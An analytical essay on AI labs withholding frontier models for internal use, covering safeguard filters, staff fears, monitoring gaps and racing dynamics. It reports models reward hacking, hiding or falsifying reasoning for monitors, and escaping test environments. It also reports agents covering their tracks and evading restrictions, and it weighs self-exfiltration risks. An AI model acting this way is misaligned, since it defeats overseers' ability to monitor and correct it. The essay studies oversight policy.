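Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely. On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, it released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says they have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5 with some of these safeguards lifted.

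Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards instead of containing it. It had asked outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, to try to defeat the cybersecurity filters, and concluded that this was extremely difficult but not impossible. Because of the release, Anthropic also assessed two more ways Fable 5 might cause harm, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work.

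The new filters are a plausible reason for the timing, since they addressed the danger Anthropic had named in April. But we can't tell from this whether Anthropic would have tested the filters longer without competitors.

### Staff who feared their companies' models

By November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that safeguards could make the next models safe enough to release. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

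The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Training by reward had made the models more capable, but also better at cheating to get the reward. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some people wanted companies to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. The first group was comparing internal use with release, and the second was comparing it with not training the models at all. In the example with risks of 1% and 0.3%, internal use is much safer than release but more dangerous than not training the model.

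The choice also depends on which danger people mainly fear, because keeping a model internal removes most of the risk that criminals will misuse it but leaves much of the risk that its own developer can't control it. The worries that Mills reports are largely about control, which strengthens the case for not training such models, at least for a company that wouldn't simply give the lead to a less careful rival by holding back.

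Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which doesn't address the concern about internal use. But six days before the article appeared, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate precautions for internal deployment, with tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring.

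Two dozen anonymous sources are good evidence that the debate was happening, but they can't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees shared these fears. A public warning that Fortune (2026) had quoted in September gives the sources' accounts some support. The speaker said that employees were more concerned the more senior they were, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

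The worried employees evidently had little false confidence in containment. Their executives may have had more, since several employees described them as out of touch with how serious the risks were. But the executives may also have understood the risks and accepted them for profit, as some of the sources feared.

### Chan and Manning's warning

Keeping a dangerous model inside the company helps less if the company's own protections are switched off. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, raised this problem at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports Chan's warning that internal models may not have had much safety testing and that developers had not put internal safeguards in place. Chan added that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they had been using the model.

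Their main evidence was the escapes from test environments that summer. Chan said, without naming a case, that missing cybersecurity safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor" in some of them. Manning pointed out that OpenAI's agents had tried to cover their tracks, and Chan said the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were very unreliable.

Both companies had already acknowledged running those tests without their usual safeguards. But these were tests of dangerous abilities, so they are weak evidence about everyday internal work.

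Anthropic's own account of Mythos offers better support for Chan's point. Mythos was the first model whose behaviour the company reviewed separately before staff could use it widely, and that review missed the worst problems. But Anthropic also monitored Mythos during internal use and detected some of the misbehaviour that way. The warning therefore seems right about gaps in testing, but too broad if it means that internal models generally have no safeguards.

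Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported in October that an outside review had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

### Racing with an unreleased model

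A company that withholds a model loses sales but can still use it to build the next one. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release a model it called Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes the company's description of this model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and says it was for internal use only. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Among the problems in the company's risk report, thezvi lists a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

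It isn't clear how much these models speed up research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early claims of major research contributions by Mythos did not hold up when examined more closely. Anthropic also attributed the advances it could identify behind Mythos to human researchers. But internal models have improved since then. Mills mentions that an unreleased research version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A model that can do this can probably help with some AI research.

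OpenAI's staff also regarded internal models as a way to work faster. When the company took a popular internal model offline for more testing in July, an employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* wrote that this came "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI was willing to lose some speed for safety, but a company might hesitate to switch such a model off because of that loss.

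Secrecy can make the race harder to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can build a lead while its rivals wait to see what it has developed. If Anthropic's rivals had been holding themselves to half speed, the six weeks between the first wide internal use of Mythos and its announcement could have given Anthropic a lead of three weeks of full-speed work. Risk reports can shorten the delay before rivals learn of a model, without a public release. However, Anthropic's February report didn't reveal Mythos, since the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6.

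Withholding a model can also slow rivals down, because they can't use it for their own research or train a model on its answers. Anthropic built similar restrictions into Fable 5, with filters that detect attempts to copy the model and requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the restrictions also benefit Anthropic, whose own staff can keep using the model for such work.

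There is little evidence that competition has already weakened internal safeguards. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race may "skip steps in the oversight process". Skipped steps are more likely to go unnoticed with internal models, because no customers are there to see them.

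### The case for internal use, and how to test it

Supporters of internal use can point out that a company has more control over a model used by its own staff than one used by millions of customers. It knows who is using the model, can examine records of its work, and can withdraw it quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this helped with a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, created new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

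Anthropic likewise learned more about Mythos from internal use than from its 24-hour review. But both companies discovered these failures by exposing their own systems to them. That may be acceptable when staff can repair the damage, but they may not be able to if a model copies itself out of the company or corrupts its successor's training. A more cautious company would start with a few users and little access, then expand both only as the evidence improved.

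Project Glasswing shows the potential benefit for defence. If partners repair a flaw before attackers have an equally capable model, many people who never use Mythos are safer. This supports sharing a model with selected defenders rather than keeping it strictly internal. Some people in Mills' article imagined another compromise, in which companies would keep the strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics.

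To show that internal use lowers total risk, a company would have to establish what it would have done otherwise. Records from before training would help. If executives would have trained and released the model anyway, keeping it internal probably reduced the risk. If executives approved the training because they could keep the model inside, the company would have to justify the whole risk of internal use.

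It would also need to report the number and severity of incidents, not only their rate. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of Mythos's responses, but that could still mean nearly 1,000 attempts in 10 million responses. For defensive work, the useful figure is the number of flaws repaired before attackers could exploit them, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it.

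An internal model's effect on its successor is the hardest to measure. If the model brings its successor forward by six months but advances safety research by only two, the company will have done four months' less safety work when the successor arrives than it would have at the original pace. A company could publish estimates of both effects and let outside evaluators check them against its research records. It would also need to show that it slows down when safety research falls behind.
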